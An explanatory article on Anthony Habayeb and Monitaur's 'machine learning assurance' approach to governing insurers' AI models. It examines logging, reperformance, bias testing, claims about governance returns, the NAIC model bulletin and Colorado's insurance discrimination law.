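# Anthony Habayeb on AI model governance and assurance in insurance

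## Habayeb, Monitaur and the idea of machine learning assurance

Anthony Habayeb is the co-founder and chief executive of Monitaur, a Boston company that sells AI governance software, mainly to insurers. AI governance means the policies, assigned responsibilities, controls and records a company uses to decide how its staff may use AI and to check that they comply. Habayeb believes that insurers should control, document and test every model that makes consequential decisions about people, throughout its life, and that doing so helps them adopt AI. This view is based on an idea from auditing, which Monitaur calls machine learning assurance: someone who did not build a model should be able to find out how it reached a particular decision and check it.

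Habayeb's background is in business. Carrier Management (2023), a trade magazine for insurance executives, reports that he worked as a consultant at Accenture and an executive at Gannett, Monster and Yahoo, then advised several AI companies. He founded Monitaur in 2019 with Andrew Clark, its chief technology officer, and Michael Herman, its lead engineer. Clark brought the auditing experience. According to Monitaur's launch announcement, he started out as an auditor, took a master's degree in data science, built models that performed audits, and began to wonder who was auditing the models. He then worked on the same problem at the bank Capital One. Habayeb had meanwhile seen doubts about trust and transparency slow the adoption of AI.

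Habayeb did not plan to work in insurance. He told Clark and Mangalik in *Responsible AI*, a 2024 episode of the company's podcast, that he was drawn in by health care and the prospect of AI that could triage patients where care is scarce. He thought governance was a boring product, but that nobody would use AI where it mattered without it. In a 2023 essay, he recalled hoping to help fight cancer and finding the insurance industry along the way. Insurance attracted him partly because of its regulation, which he described to Carrier Management as decentralized and complex. That left room for software between new technology and the people responsible for protecting consumers.

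Monitaur announced in March 2023 that Habayeb had joined the board of the IRES Foundation, which promotes education among insurance regulators and teaches companies about state regulation. According to *Anthony Habayeb*, a short biography from NOLHGA, the national body for the funds that protect customers of failed life and health insurers, he has frequently contributed to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) on AI risk. Former heads of the Ohio and Arizona insurance departments have joined Monitaur's advisory board.

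The company is small. It raised $2.6 million in 2021 (Carrier Management, 2021), $4.6 million in 2023 and $6 million in 2024. Monitaur (2024) names the car insurer Progressive as a customer, along with CAPE Analytics and Nayya, two AI companies that serve the industry. Habayeb acknowledged on the podcast that regulation is good for Monitaur and that he and Clark might therefore seem biased. That is a reason to want evidence from outside the company, though it does not make the argument wrong.

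### Models in insurance, and the states that supervise them

Insurers use models at most points where they deal with a customer. A pricing model estimates what a policy will cost in claims, and so what premium to charge. An underwriting model helps decide whether to offer the policy and on what terms. After a loss, claims models estimate the cost or send the file to the right adjuster, and fraud models flag claims for investigation. Many prices still come from a generalized linear model, a long-established statistical formula that combines factors such as age, vehicle and address. Many people would not call it AI. Machine learning models find their own patterns in much larger datasets, and it is harder to see from the outside why an applicant got a particular result.

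Habayeb wants the amount of governance to depend on how a model affects people, regardless of the technology it uses. On the podcast, he was relaxed about a chatbot that helps staff find internal documents, which he contrasted with a system that diagnoses diabetes.

The states regulate American insurance, an arrangement Congress confirmed in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Each state has its own insurance department, which licenses insurers, oversees their prices and policy wording, and examines their conduct and finances. A national insurer therefore answers to some fifty supervisors, who draft common guidance through their association, the NAIC. The NAIC can write templates, called model laws and model bulletins, but it cannot bind insurers. Each state decides whether to adopt the text, change it or not use it. In Milliman's *Critical Point 59 artificial intelligence global trends*,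 a podcast from an actuarial consultancy, Robert Eaton said that a number of states took up the NAIC's 2023 bulletin on AI, while Colorado issued its own regulation.

When Monitaur started, the NAIC had only general principles to offer. Habayeb praised this kind of "soft law" in an early issue of *Following the Thread*, his company's newsletter, because it set out the regulator's concerns (transparency, bias, accountability) and left each company to show which controls it had built in response. He expected regulators to forgive some mistakes, but not to forgive a company that deployed a high-impact system and could not show how it was managing those concerns.

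### What banks had already built

Banks practiced model risk management before insurers talked much about AI. They list, validate, monitor and independently review their models, because wrong models cause losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out their expectations for this work in 2011, in a guidance letter known as SR 11-7.

Organizations usually divide this work into three lines of defense so that nobody checks their own work. The people who build and use a model are the first line and are responsible for its risks. A separate risk team, the second line, sets standards and challenges the builders' work. Internal auditors, the third line, check that the first two have done their jobs.

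In a letter he signed for Monitaur to the US standards agency NIST, Clark (2021) wrote that companies were applying all this badly to machine learning. The same staff often built and evaluated a model. Where a separate risk team existed, it tended to treat machine learning as nothing new and to rely on aggregate statistics. Clark also wanted audits of individual decisions. If a model is right 95 times in 100, an auditor cannot tell from that figure whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

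### What machine learning assurance consists of

Monitaur defines machine learning assurance as a process, built on controls, that uses software and human oversight to establish confidence in a system and make it verifiable. To auditors, a control is a fixed step that somebody must carry out and be able to show they carried out, such as a second person's approval before a model goes live. The fullest account of the idea is Monitaur's *Machine Learning Assurance*, an undated white paper with no named author, whose latest cited source is from March 2020. The paper's account rests on three principles.

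"Operational system context" means that an outsider can learn what the model is for, what could go wrong, where the data came from and how the builders changed it, how they tested the model, and who monitors it now. "Verifiability" means that a reviewer can retrieve a single decision, even months later, and examine it under the conditions in which it was made. In the company's example, a credit card customer's limit rose by $10,000. The reviewer should be able to find that transaction, feed the same inputs to the same model and get the same answer. Auditors call this reperformance and do something similar when they recalculate a client's cash flows. The last principle, "objective third parties", requires a reviewer who did not build the model, such as an internal auditor.

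An earlier Monitaur blog post, *A brief introduction to Machine Learning Assurance*, listed five tenets, with logging and reperformance as separate items. The white paper combines these two under verifiability, which makes sense because nobody can rerun a decision without a log of it.

Monitaur borrowed its working method from CRISP-DM, a framework from a European data project of the 1990s that divides a modeling job into business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modeling, evaluation and deployment. The company maps ten controls onto these stages, which the white paper credits to Clark. Some controls are technical, such as the requirement that builders separate training data from test data before transforming either, so that no information about the test data leaks into training. Others concern people, such as the requirement in Monitaur's *The Top 10 AI & ML Controls*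 for a named executive who answers for a model's biases and erratic results.

The software then did four jobs:

- **Record.** A small program beside the model logs every decision as it happens, with all the inputs, the output, the model version, and the names of the developer and business owner. It also computes a fingerprint of the model's files, so that any change to them registers as a new version.
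- **Audit.** Through a web page, a reviewer with no technical training finds a single decision, checks its inputs and reruns it, either exactly or with one input altered to see what would have happened.
- **Monitor.** The system raises an alert when incoming data or the model's behavior drifts from what the builders saw in testing, or when results cross a limit set for traits such as age, sex or race.
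- **Assure.** The company exports reports for an auditor.

In *Following the Thread*, Habayeb noted that planes carry flight recorders because people want to know afterwards what happened, and asked for a similar record when a model makes a decision that somebody is unhappy with. The comparison works well for a single complaint but less well for slow, widespread harm. Everyone notices a plane crash, but when a model refuses slightly too many people of one kind, each refusal looks ordinary. Monitoring has to catch that pattern, which it can do only if somebody has decided to measure it.

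### From policy to proof

The early product reviewed decisions after they were made. In April 2022 Monitaur added GovernML, a program that started much earlier, with the rules a company sets for itself, under the slogan "from policy to proof". In the announcement, Monitaur (2022) argued that discussions of AI risk focused too narrowly on explainability, monitoring and bias tests, and neglected policies and human oversight.

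Habayeb described how Monitaur's software works to Stephen Swoyer of Inside Analysis. The governance team writes its policies, then picks from 32 ready-made cards that set out risks and the controls for them. The software assigns the work by email to particular people, who attach evidence that they have done it. Someone verifies the evidence, and the company can print a report of the whole process. In VentureBeat's *Monitaur launches GovernML to manage AI data lifecycle*, he gave examples of what such a file should show about bias: whether anyone evaluated the data for it, whether the developers had training in the ethics policy, whether the model targets the right measure, and whether the lawyers signed off.

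Monitaur later arranged the sequence in three stages, Define, Manage and Automate. OECD's *Monitaur AI Governance Platform*, a catalogue entry in the company's own words, presents them as a path from written policy to technical evidence. The last stage still includes the 2020 recorder. Monitaur's current product page, *AI Governance Platform*, pairs the recorder with FlightSim, which tests a model on synthetic cases before launch and gives it letter grades. The company says this stage can automatically provide evidence for nearly 40% of required controls. People still have to supply the rest, so the quality of most of the evidence depends on how carefully they do it.

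### A declined application

In a hypothetical case, a 46-year-old man applies online for a $500,000 life insurance policy. The insurer's underwriting model scores his risk at 0.71. The insurer declines anyone above 0.65, so it rejects him within a minute. Two months later he complains, and a compliance officer who did not help build the model opens the record.

She starts with the inputs: his age, his build, his answers about smoking, and a prescription history that the insurer bought from a data vendor, with one entry for a heart drug. The decision came from version 3.2 of the model. The fingerprint of the files running that day matches the one on the approval form, which the head of underwriting signed in March. The test results are attached to the form. They show how well the scores had ranked past customers by death rate and how refusals were distributed by sex and age band, all within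 the limits in the insurer's policy. She runs his inputs through version 3.2 and gets 0.71. When she removes the heart drug, the score drops to 0.58.

If the log is sound, she can now show that the approved model produced the refusal from the data on file, under the company's own rule. She also knows what to ask him about. If the prescription belongs to someone else with the same name, the insurer can correct the entry and offer him a policy.

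She could not have learned from the exact rerun that the entry was wrong, since a model fed the same false input returns the same bad answer every time. A matching score also does not show that 0.65 is a sensible cut-off, or that people who score 0.71 die sooner. If a later study of claims found that they do not, or that the refusals fall much more heavily on Black applicants, a pattern the insurer never tested for because it does not collect race, the whole file would still be in order.

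Clark allows for this in the letter to NIST, which asks for further tests of performance and bias after the reviewer has understood the context and rerun some decisions. These tests include running sampled cases from different demographic groups through the model to check whether its error rates are equal across groups and whether a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others.

On the podcast, the two founders disagreed about whether good practice removes bias. Clark suggested that a company with the right people, budget and data management would end up with an unbiased model. Habayeb objected that a model can be responsible and still biased, because models are meant to distinguish between cases. He thought the company should define which bias it means and explain why any that remains is appropriate. Habayeb's argument is stronger, at least for insurance, where charging riskier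 customers more is central to the business. But an insurer could still define and thoroughly document an unfair standard.

The white paper acknowledges that old model versions, changed computing environments and privacy rules also put practical limits on reperformance. Generative AI adds a more fundamental difficulty, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a rerun that doesn't match the original may not indicate a fault. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports exploratory research which found that governance frameworks built for deterministic models, which always return the same output for the same input, are under strain from generative AI.

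The white paper includes its own invented insurance case, in which state regulators withhold approval of a life insurer's model until the insurer can rerun the model's decisions. The company labels the story illustrative, and it is not evidence that any regulator has reasoned this way.

### Explainability and understanding

Monitaur's recorder used two published techniques to produce limited explanations of a model's answers. Anchors looks for a few conditions that are enough to fix the answer, and Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that influenced it most. Habayeb has never thought such explanations do much to solve the problem. He told Inside Analysis that explainability would become a commodity, given the supply of free tools, and that auditors do not care why the data science team thinks something happened; they want to test it. On the podcast he called explainability "literally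 a library", meaning a package of code that any programmer can install. He used "understanding" more broadly, to mean that everyone with a stake in the model knows what is going on and who did which part of the work.

Researchers have had similar doubts about the tools. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticize the habit of assuming that an algorithm makes a model explainable and that explainability then brings a goal such as trust. Others use the word more generously than Habayeb does. Flach (2021) ties understanding to the process of explaining and to what the listener already knows, which comes close to what Habayeb wants, although he dislikes the name. He objects to a product category, and has softened on the word itself, granting on the podcast that its popularity brought people other than technologists into the discussion.

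Marcin Detyniecki, chief data scientist at the insurer AXA, points out that an expert, a regulator and a client need different explanations of the same model. The man in the invented case needs to hear about the heart drug. His state's insurance department would ask for the refusal rates and the name on the approval form.

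## Does governance help insurers adopt AI?

Habayeb believes sensible regulation gets more AI into use because it makes companies pay for work their model builders already want to do. He made this argument in 2024 on Monitaur's podcast, The AI Fundamentalists, when co-host Sid Mangalik asked whether rules slow modeling down or improve it.

Habayeb argued that regulation can help insurers adopt AI by getting modelers the support they need. He described companies that expect one data scientist to build and deploy a model, design the software around it, build the data pipelines and monitor the results. The average person cannot do all this, he said, and should not have to, since somebody else ought to check the work. Insurance regulators ask companies to test their models, know where the data comes from, show that they chose a suitable model and monitor its performance. In his view, no good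 modeler would object to these requirements, but many cannot get the time or money to meet them. Once a rule requires the work, modelers can admit they need help, and the company has a reason to provide it. The systems improve, and people can then use AI where it really matters. Mangalik added that people will stop using AI if it badly hurts someone or causes a financial collapse every three months.

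If testing and monitoring make models better, a company that wants to earn more should fund them without a regulator's prompting. Some don't, and Habayeb's answer was that executives often don't know what they are missing because their teams can't explain why they need testing and monitoring. He and Clark had seen this happen, and his explanation is plausible, but people who talk to a governance vendor are not a representative sample of model builders.

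The argument also works only for rules that require what good builders want. If a rule requires a form that nobody reads, filling it in leaves the same data scientist less time for testing. Habayeb allowed for this by saying that regulation helps "if done correctly". He also conceded that it means extra work and will add cost "for sure", but he thought the cost worth paying, as with seatbelts. He acknowledged Monitaur's commercial interest, but said he generally favors free markets and would rather good practice did not depend on regulation.

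The hosts were harder on opponents of regulation than Habayeb was. Clark suggested that companies protesting loudly either had something to hide or feared that their products would not meet a higher standard. Habayeb replied that plenty of companies were doing good work, and described the chief risk officer of a huge global company who had told a conference that the EU's AI Act did not scare them. That company already kept a list of its models, had independent reviewers for the high-risk ones, and tested for bias. Such a company would need little extra work to comply, so the officer's confidence doesn't show how hard compliance would be for a company starting from nothing.

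Some opponents also object for reasons Clark did not consider. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* criticizes state bills that would require monitoring and written risk plans, and would expose both the developer and the user of a system to negligence claims. A builder might get a testing budget because of such a law, while the company's lawyers stop the project because they are worried about the claims.

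### "Responsible AI" and biased models

Habayeb told the hosts that "responsible" was "just the wrong word", because it implies that everyone who built models before was irresponsible. He was also wary of the market growing around the phrase. New governance companies seemed to appear every week or month, and he found it hard to tell which would do the work. As with "explainability", he still credited the phrase with widening the discussion, in this case to ethics.

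Habayeb argued, against Clark, that a well-governed model can still be biased, and he distinguished technical bias from societal bias. If a car insurer's model overestimates the claims of drivers under 25 by 4%, that is a technical error the modelers can correct. But a model might predict claims accurately and still lead to higher prices in poor neighborhoods. Somebody with authority then has to decide whether those prices are acceptable, because refitting an accurate model will not resolve that question. Clark later granted that not all bias is bad, and Mangalik treated fairness as a further step, in which a company corrects for inequities that the model has learned from society.

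For this reason Habayeb tells companies to write their policies before they buy tools. A data scientist cannot test a pricing model for unfairness until the company has said what it considers unfair. He repeated the advice in Monitaur's *CIO chat*, an interview about insurers and AI: "you first just need to build some policies and establish some visibility." The advice is reasonable, but Habayeb has a commercial interest in it because Monitaur also sells help with the policies.

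He described two ways companies fail at this stage. Some set up a committee of people with opinions but give them no framework, so nothing gets written down. Others hand the job to a single department. If IT runs governance alone, it logs and monitors everything and considers the job done without asking what a good or bad result would be. Lawyers and compliance staff working alone write policies too abstract for engineers to carry out. He said the companies that do best get these departments to agree before putting anything into operation, and don't treat the job as finished once they have bought something.

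### Two to three times better returns

Habayeb has since put more weight on profit. Monitaur's *Governance as a roadmap for AI transformation in insurance*, based on an interview at a 2025 industry conference, describes compliance as "table stakes" and says customers are motivated primarily by excitement about AI's business potential. In the *CIO chat*, the company wrote that Habayeb had noticed companies with more advanced AI governance getting two to three times better returns on their AI investment. Monitaur's *AI Governance Newsletter* (2026) repeated this claim as fact in February.

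Neither page names the original study or defines "advanced" or "return". The study cannot be traced, so its design, sample and sponsor cannot be assessed. The figure appears in Monitaur's paraphrase, not in Habayeb's quoted words, and "noticed" may mean only that he had formed an impression from companies he knew.

The closest published match to Habayeb's figure comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) surveyed 360 respondents from organizations with at least 250 full-time employees, in every industry except IT software. Organizations that regularly assessed their AI systems were over three times more likely to achieve high value from generative AI. The ratio was 2 for organizations that tailored guidance to users' roles and 1.9 for those that bought a governance product from a vendor. These ratios compare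 the chance of reporting high value, not the size of the return. If 10 in 100 companies without assessments report high value, and 30 in 100 with them do, the ratio is three even if all 40 earned the same amount. Another possible source is an older survey of 1,000 executives by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. According to CIO Dive, more executives at the leading companies in that survey credited responsible AI with better products and innovation. Nothing links Habayeb's figure to either survey.

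Even a sound study that found this correlation would not show that governance caused the returns. A well-run company with clean data and money to spend is likely to have both good governance and profitable AI. Success can also come before governance, since few companies build an audit program for a tool that hardly anyone uses. Gartner's largest ratio, 3.3, is for organizations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk and trusted users, and a company is more likely to do that when the first uses have gone well. The problem is clearer in a 2026 Grant Thornton survey covered by the Journal of Accountancy, in which 58% of companies that had fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. A pilot is too small to bring in much revenue, however well the company governs it.

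Better returns may not mean more adoption, either. Suppose an insurer has ten AI projects, four of which would lose money. If a governance review stops those four and one good project, the average return on the remaining five goes up, which may please shareholders, but the insurer runs half as many AI projects.

Monitaur has also overstated other people's findings. EY (2025), which sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries. According to The GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*, companies with stronger oversight were 34% more likely to report revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. Monitaur's *4 ways to make an ROI case for AI governance* reports these results correctly and acknowledges that no single calculation captures the value of governance. But Monitaur's *What the best AI governance programs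 have in common* turns the first result into "roughly 35% higher revenue impact". The original finding doesn't show how much any company's revenue grew, only how likely companies were to report growth. If half of the other companies reported growth, for example, about two-thirds of those with stronger oversight did.

The same article says Monitaur's customers have documented 3 to 5% better system performance and 30% more completed projects. These figures are more modest and more believable than a doubling or tripling of returns, though the company does not explain how the customers measured them. Monitaur's sales material also promises clients an eightfold increase in "governed AI projects", which a client could partly achieve by registering models it already had.

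Evidence from outside the insurance industry gives some support to the claim that governance improves quality. *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024) describes a national survey in which company officials ranked product quality as the area that gained most from responsible AI practices, ahead of lower legal and regulatory risk. The officials were judging their own programs, but the result fits Habayeb's argument that builders with more support produce better systems.

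### Why some insurers do not use AI

In four surveys between 2021 and 2025, the NAIC asked insurers that don't use AI why. Their answers can help show whether weak governance or unclear rules keep insurers away from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reviews the results. The reasons below for homeowners insurers also draw on InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*, and those for health insurers on a memo from the NAIC (2025).

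| Insurers surveyed | Minimum size, in most cases | Using, planning or exploring AI | Leading reasons for not using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 2021 | $75 million in premiums | 88% | No compelling business reason; lack of resources and expertise |
| Homeowners, 2023 | $50 million | 70% | No compelling business reason; waiting for regulatory guidance; lack of resources and expertise |
| Life, 2023 | $250 million, or 10,000 people covered | 58% | No compelling business reason; risk too great for current strategy; old computer systems; lack of resources and expertise |
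| Health, 2025 | $250 million, or a significant market share | 84% | No compelling business reason; lack of resources and expertise; old computer systems; risk too great for current strategy |

The most common reason for not using AI has little to do with governance. Of the 67 life insurers that were not using it, 48 saw no compelling business reason to, and a better control program would not give them one. Habayeb's argument applies more directly to the 26 that thought the risk too great for their strategy, since controls might reduce it to an acceptable level. The responses from homeowners' insurers waiting for guidance also support his argument up to a point, although wanting to know what the rules will be is different from wanting more of them. The shortage of resources and expertise could support or weaken his argument, because an insurer without enough people to build a model will also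 struggle to find an independent reviewer for it.

These surveys cannot show whether compliance costs deter insurers from using AI. The NAIC (2024) questionnaire for health insurers offered nine answers, and the cost of compliance was not among them, although a company could choose "other". Only seven companies in that survey had no plans to use AI. The car, homeowners' and life surveys came before the NAIC issued its model bulletin on AI in December 2023.

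The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 European countries. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most had got no further than a proof of concept. A summary by the consultancy iason lists regulatory compliance among the most significant barriers, alongside data protection, cybersecurity and a shortage of skilled staff. The law firm DLA Piper also notes that several companies found the complexity of the rules a significant obstacle. Yet according to Lehtmets, most insurers in the survey thought the AI Act's provisions on generative AI were useful for ensuring that their suppliers were reliable. An insurer could find it burdensome to report to several regulators and still value the requirements placed on its software vendors.

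There is little evidence on whether governance speeds up adoption. Gartner's *45% of Organizations With High AI Maturity Keep AI Projects Operational* (2025) found that 45% of leaders in organizations with high AI maturity kept projects running for three years or more, compared with 20% in organizations with low maturity. This measures how long projects last rather than how soon they start, and Gartner credits engineering and the choice of projects as well as governance. In its own business case, Monitaur asks customers to consider the value of AI projects "sitting in the governance backlog". The company offers this as a reason to buy software that clears the backlog, but the backlog exists because governance takes time.

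The effect of governance is hardest to judge for small insurers, because the NAIC's size thresholds left most of them out and Gartner's survey on generative AI excluded organizations with fewer than 250 employees. The burden is probably heavier for them, since much of the cost does not shrink with the company. If a basic program costs $300,000 a year, an invented figure, it takes 0.5% of premiums at an insurer that collects $60 million and 0.005% at one that collects $6 billion. The small insurer may have fewer models to govern, which would narrow the gap, but it still needs a policy and somebody to review the models it has. Miguel Edwards, who interviewed Habayeb for the *CIO chat*, advises insurers with premiums of $100 million to $500 million, according to Profiles in Risk's *Miguel Edwards, Founder and Principal Consultant at FiveM Consulting*. A figure for returns among companies of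 that size would have been useful to his clients.

### Insuring other companies' AI

In his 2023 essay for Carrier Management, Habayeb also argued that insurers should govern their own AI because doing so would better prepare them to evaluate and insure other companies' AI. Highways, office buildings and new medical devices all depend on insurance, and he expected AI to depend on it too. Monitaur returned to the idea in 2026, arguing that underwriters need evidence of good governance whether a policy covers AI risk explicitly or without mentioning it.

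Experience of this kind should help an underwriter read a client's file, because someone who has had to produce test results and approvals for an insurer's own pricing model is more likely to notice when a client's are missing or worthless. Setting the price is harder, because the underwriter also needs to know how often such systems fail and how much each failure costs. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*, von Gablenz, whose team insures AI systems, says that "adding new underwriting questions is not sufficient." The team employs research scientists to quantify the risk of models whose workings outsiders cannot see. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, argues, as Habayeb does, that insurers should demand good practice from clients, but warns that one small flaw in a model can affect many decisions. An insurer with fifty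 clients that all rely on the same faulty model could face fifty claims at once, even if each client kept excellent records.

Insurance can also make clients less careful, since someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. An essay published by LawAI, whose author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, lists the usual remedies: safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer clients, audits, and refusal to pay when a client has broken the terms. Habayeb's argument is most convincing for audits, where an insurer's staff could use what they learned from checking their own models.

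## The NAIC model bulletin and Colorado's insurance law

In the summer of 2023 the NAIC published a draft bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and Habayeb commented on it point by point. The NAIC adopted a revised version that December. Colorado had already passed a law that goes further by requiring rules under which insurers test their models for unfair discrimination.

### What the bulletin asks for

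The bulletin is a template for a letter from a state insurance department to the insurers it licenses. It relies on existing state laws against unfair trade practices, unfair handling of claims, and prices that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Insurers must obey those laws however they reach a decision. In the adopted text, the NAIC (2023) adds that AI without proper controls can make inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory decisions more likely. Departments therefore expect every insurer to write and maintain a governance program for any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions.

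Senior managers run the program and answer to the board or one of its committees. The program sets policies for each stage of a system's life and establishes a way to tell affected consumers that AI is in use. Its risk controls include a list of the company's predictive models, records of how staff built them and where the data came from, and repeated testing. The tests should look for drift, the loss of accuracy when new data no longer resembles the data the model learned from.

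Before buying a model or data from a vendor, an insurer should check that decisions based on it will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Where possible, the contract should give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The last part of the bulletin lists what an examiner may request, including the written program, the list of models, and the data sources, test results and thresholds for any model under investigation.

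Insurers decide how strict their controls should be based on their own assessment of the risk to consumers. They consider the kind of decision, the possible harm, how much humans are involved, how well they can explain the result, and how much they rely on vendors. The bulletin defines the degree of harm as economic, which doesn't suit health insurance well because refusing treatment may also harm a patient's health.

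### Legal force and adoption

Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, chaired the committee that produced the bulletin. *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) quotes her describing it as "an interpretive bulletin". In a webinar with Habayeb, summarized in AAIS's *Advancing AI in Insurance*, Mary Block of Vermont's insurance regulator likewise said that the bulletin explains what regulators expect under existing law and is not a statute. Insurers may show that they comply by other means. But a department can enforce the underlying laws, and can investigate an insurer's models whether or not the company has a written program.

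By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, and the other 22 states have neither adopted the bulletin nor issued their own. The NAIC's count does not show whether each state kept every part of the bulletin, and states can add to it later. Connecticut, which adopted it in February 2024, now proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, with mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026).

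### Habayeb's comments on the draft

In *ML Assurance Newsletter*, Habayeb (2023) welcomed the draft as a streamlined summary of model risk management. He and Clark followed up in September with a letter on behalf of Monitaur, and the NAIC (2023) published it with 23 other responses.

Habayeb thought many of the requirements were good modeling practice that would lead to better AI as well as compliance. His examples included tracing data, watching for drift, making results reproducible, and benchmarking, which means comparing a model with alternatives of a different type. An insurer that benchmarks might find that a simple formula predicts claims as well as a neural network. The final text keeps most of his examples but drops benchmarking. It also adds the notice to consumers. His argument that governance is worth the effort because it produces better models does not cover the notice, which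 may be fair to consumers but does not improve a model.

He also liked that the draft covered the whole life of an AI system. The draft did not name the stages, and Monitaur suggested in its letter the six from CRISP-DM, the framework on which it bases its own controls. Regulators instead chose eight stages that run from design to retirement. Their list suits Habayeb's purpose better than Monitaur's, because CRISP-DM ends at deployment and he wants insurers to control models for as long as they use them.

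Habayeb approved of the regulators' decision not to dictate particular bias tests in the draft, since different models and uses need different approaches, but he did not want testing itself to be optional. Regulators had written in the draft that a shortage of reliable demographic data made direct testing difficult, so they would also have to rely on governance. Monitaur replied in a letter to the NAIC that accepted statistical methods exist despite the shortage, and that regulators should consistently expect insurers to evaluate bias. Regulators removed the passage about missing data from the final text and still left the choice of tests to insurers. They now expect insurers' controls to address "bias analysis and minimization", but they only encourage testing for bias, which is less than Monitaur requested.

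Habayeb predicted some discussion about scope, because the draft covered models that most people would not call AI, such as generalized linear models. NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, did ask whether regulators had meant to include predictive models. The final title no longer mentions them, and the NAIC now defines AI as technology that performs functions normally associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning. But an "AI system" is still any machine-based system whose output, such as a prediction, influences decisions. A generalized linear model fitted to past claims meets that description, so an insurer would be unwise to leave its pricing formulas out of the program.

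Habayeb objected mainly to the draft's suggestion of a central or federated committee drawn from every part of the company. He said that deciding by committee does not scale, and he preferred the three lines of defense. In the letter, he and Clark accepted that cross-functional teams can help set policy, but wanted a separate risk team, well paid and rewarded for finding problems, to validate the models.

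A rough calculation supports him for large insurers. A committee of nine that spends an hour on each of 200 models uses 1,800 hours a year, about one full-time job, and most of its members could not check the code. A small insurer with six models would need only 54 hours for the same committee and might struggle to pay for one independent validator. The final text allows both approaches, giving committees as one example of how to organize accountability and independent decision-makers and lines of defense as another. It does not include the explicit call for independent validation that Monitaur wanted.

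Habayeb's last point was that regulators should reconcile the bulletin with insurers' existing model filings and examinations. He thought good governance records could streamline both. The final text does not settle this. Insurers may fold the AI program into their existing risk management, which avoids some duplication inside the company, but regulators do not promise lighter filings or examinations. They also removed a sentence from the draft saying that a documented program would facilitate investigations.

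Monitaur's letter probably influenced one phrase. The draft covered how insurers detect "errors or unfair discrimination" in predictive models, and the company suggested "errors, performance issues, outliers, and/or Biases". Regulators added performance issues and outliers but kept "unfair discrimination", which has a legal meaning. They did not adopt a suggestion closer to machine learning assurance, that records should be detailed enough for a competent outsider to understand the inputs and how the system produced its output. The final text refers only to "data and record retention".

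### Consumer advocates and trade groups

Birny Birnbaum, executive director of the Center for Economic Justice, thought the draft regulated process and ignored results. In slides among the responses that the NAIC published, he argued that companies had tested for racial discrimination in credit, employment and insurance for over 40 years under federal law, so governance should not replace testing. He also doubted that insurance departments had enough skilled staff to audit the method each insurer had devised, and argued that regulators could compare insurers quickly if they all reported the same measures. In *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025), he calls the final version "devoid of any actual guidance" and sums up its message as "obey the law".

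Birrane told Hilton that regulators fundamentally disagree about proxy discrimination, in which a neutral factor stands in for a protected trait such as race. A bulletin that addressed it would not have been adopted, so the committee wrote one that regulators could agree on.

Birnbaum is right that an insurer could follow the bulletin without meeting any particular standard of fairness. In a state that has adopted it, however, an examiner can ask an insurer for a list of its models and the tests behind each one, and an insurer that has neither will have to say so. The examiner still cannot hold two insurers to the same standard, because each insurer chooses its own.

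The InsurTech Coalition, a group of young technology-based insurers, also wanted regulators to look at outcomes instead of paperwork. Unlike Birnbaum, it wanted departments to examine AI only after they had found a problem with an insurer's practices. Examiners would then miss harm that only routine measurement reveals.

Trade groups also objected to the word "bias", which the draft defined as differential treatment that favors or disfavors a person or group. Monitaur called the definition technically valuable in its letter, but the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) preferred "unfair discrimination", which insurance law already defines. The objection is reasonable, since insurers are supposed to treat riskier customers differently.

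Regulators deleted the definition of "bias" but left the word in five places. According to Hilton, Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC complained that this created a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws". Birnbaum proposed replacing the word with "unfair discrimination" in all five places. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, was inclined to remove "bias" because regulators had not agreed on what it was. The committee kept the text. Iowa abstained but adopted the bulletin eleven months later. Insurers now have to analyze and minimize bias without a definition in the bulletin, which makes Habayeb's advice to write down which bias they mean more useful.

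### How Colorado defines unfair discrimination

Colorado's governor signed SB21-169, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), on July 6, 2021. The law bans unfair discrimination against people because of their race, skin color, ethnic or national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity and expression. It focuses particularly on external consumer data that insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting, such as credit scores, social media habits, home ownership and court records.

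*Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), in the Colorado Revised Statutes, sets three conditions for unfair discrimination. The data, or a model built on it, must correlate with a protected trait. Its use must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait. That outcome must also exceed the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

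Suppose a car insurer's use of credit scores raises Black drivers' premiums by 12% on average. If their claims also cost 12% more, the higher price matches the losses and does not meet the last condition. If their claims cost only 5% more, losses do not explain the other seven percentage points, and the insurer may have discriminated unfairly under the definition, which does not mention intent.

Colorado has a separate general law on automated decisions, SB 26-189. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of the law's draft rules.

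### Regulation 10-1-1

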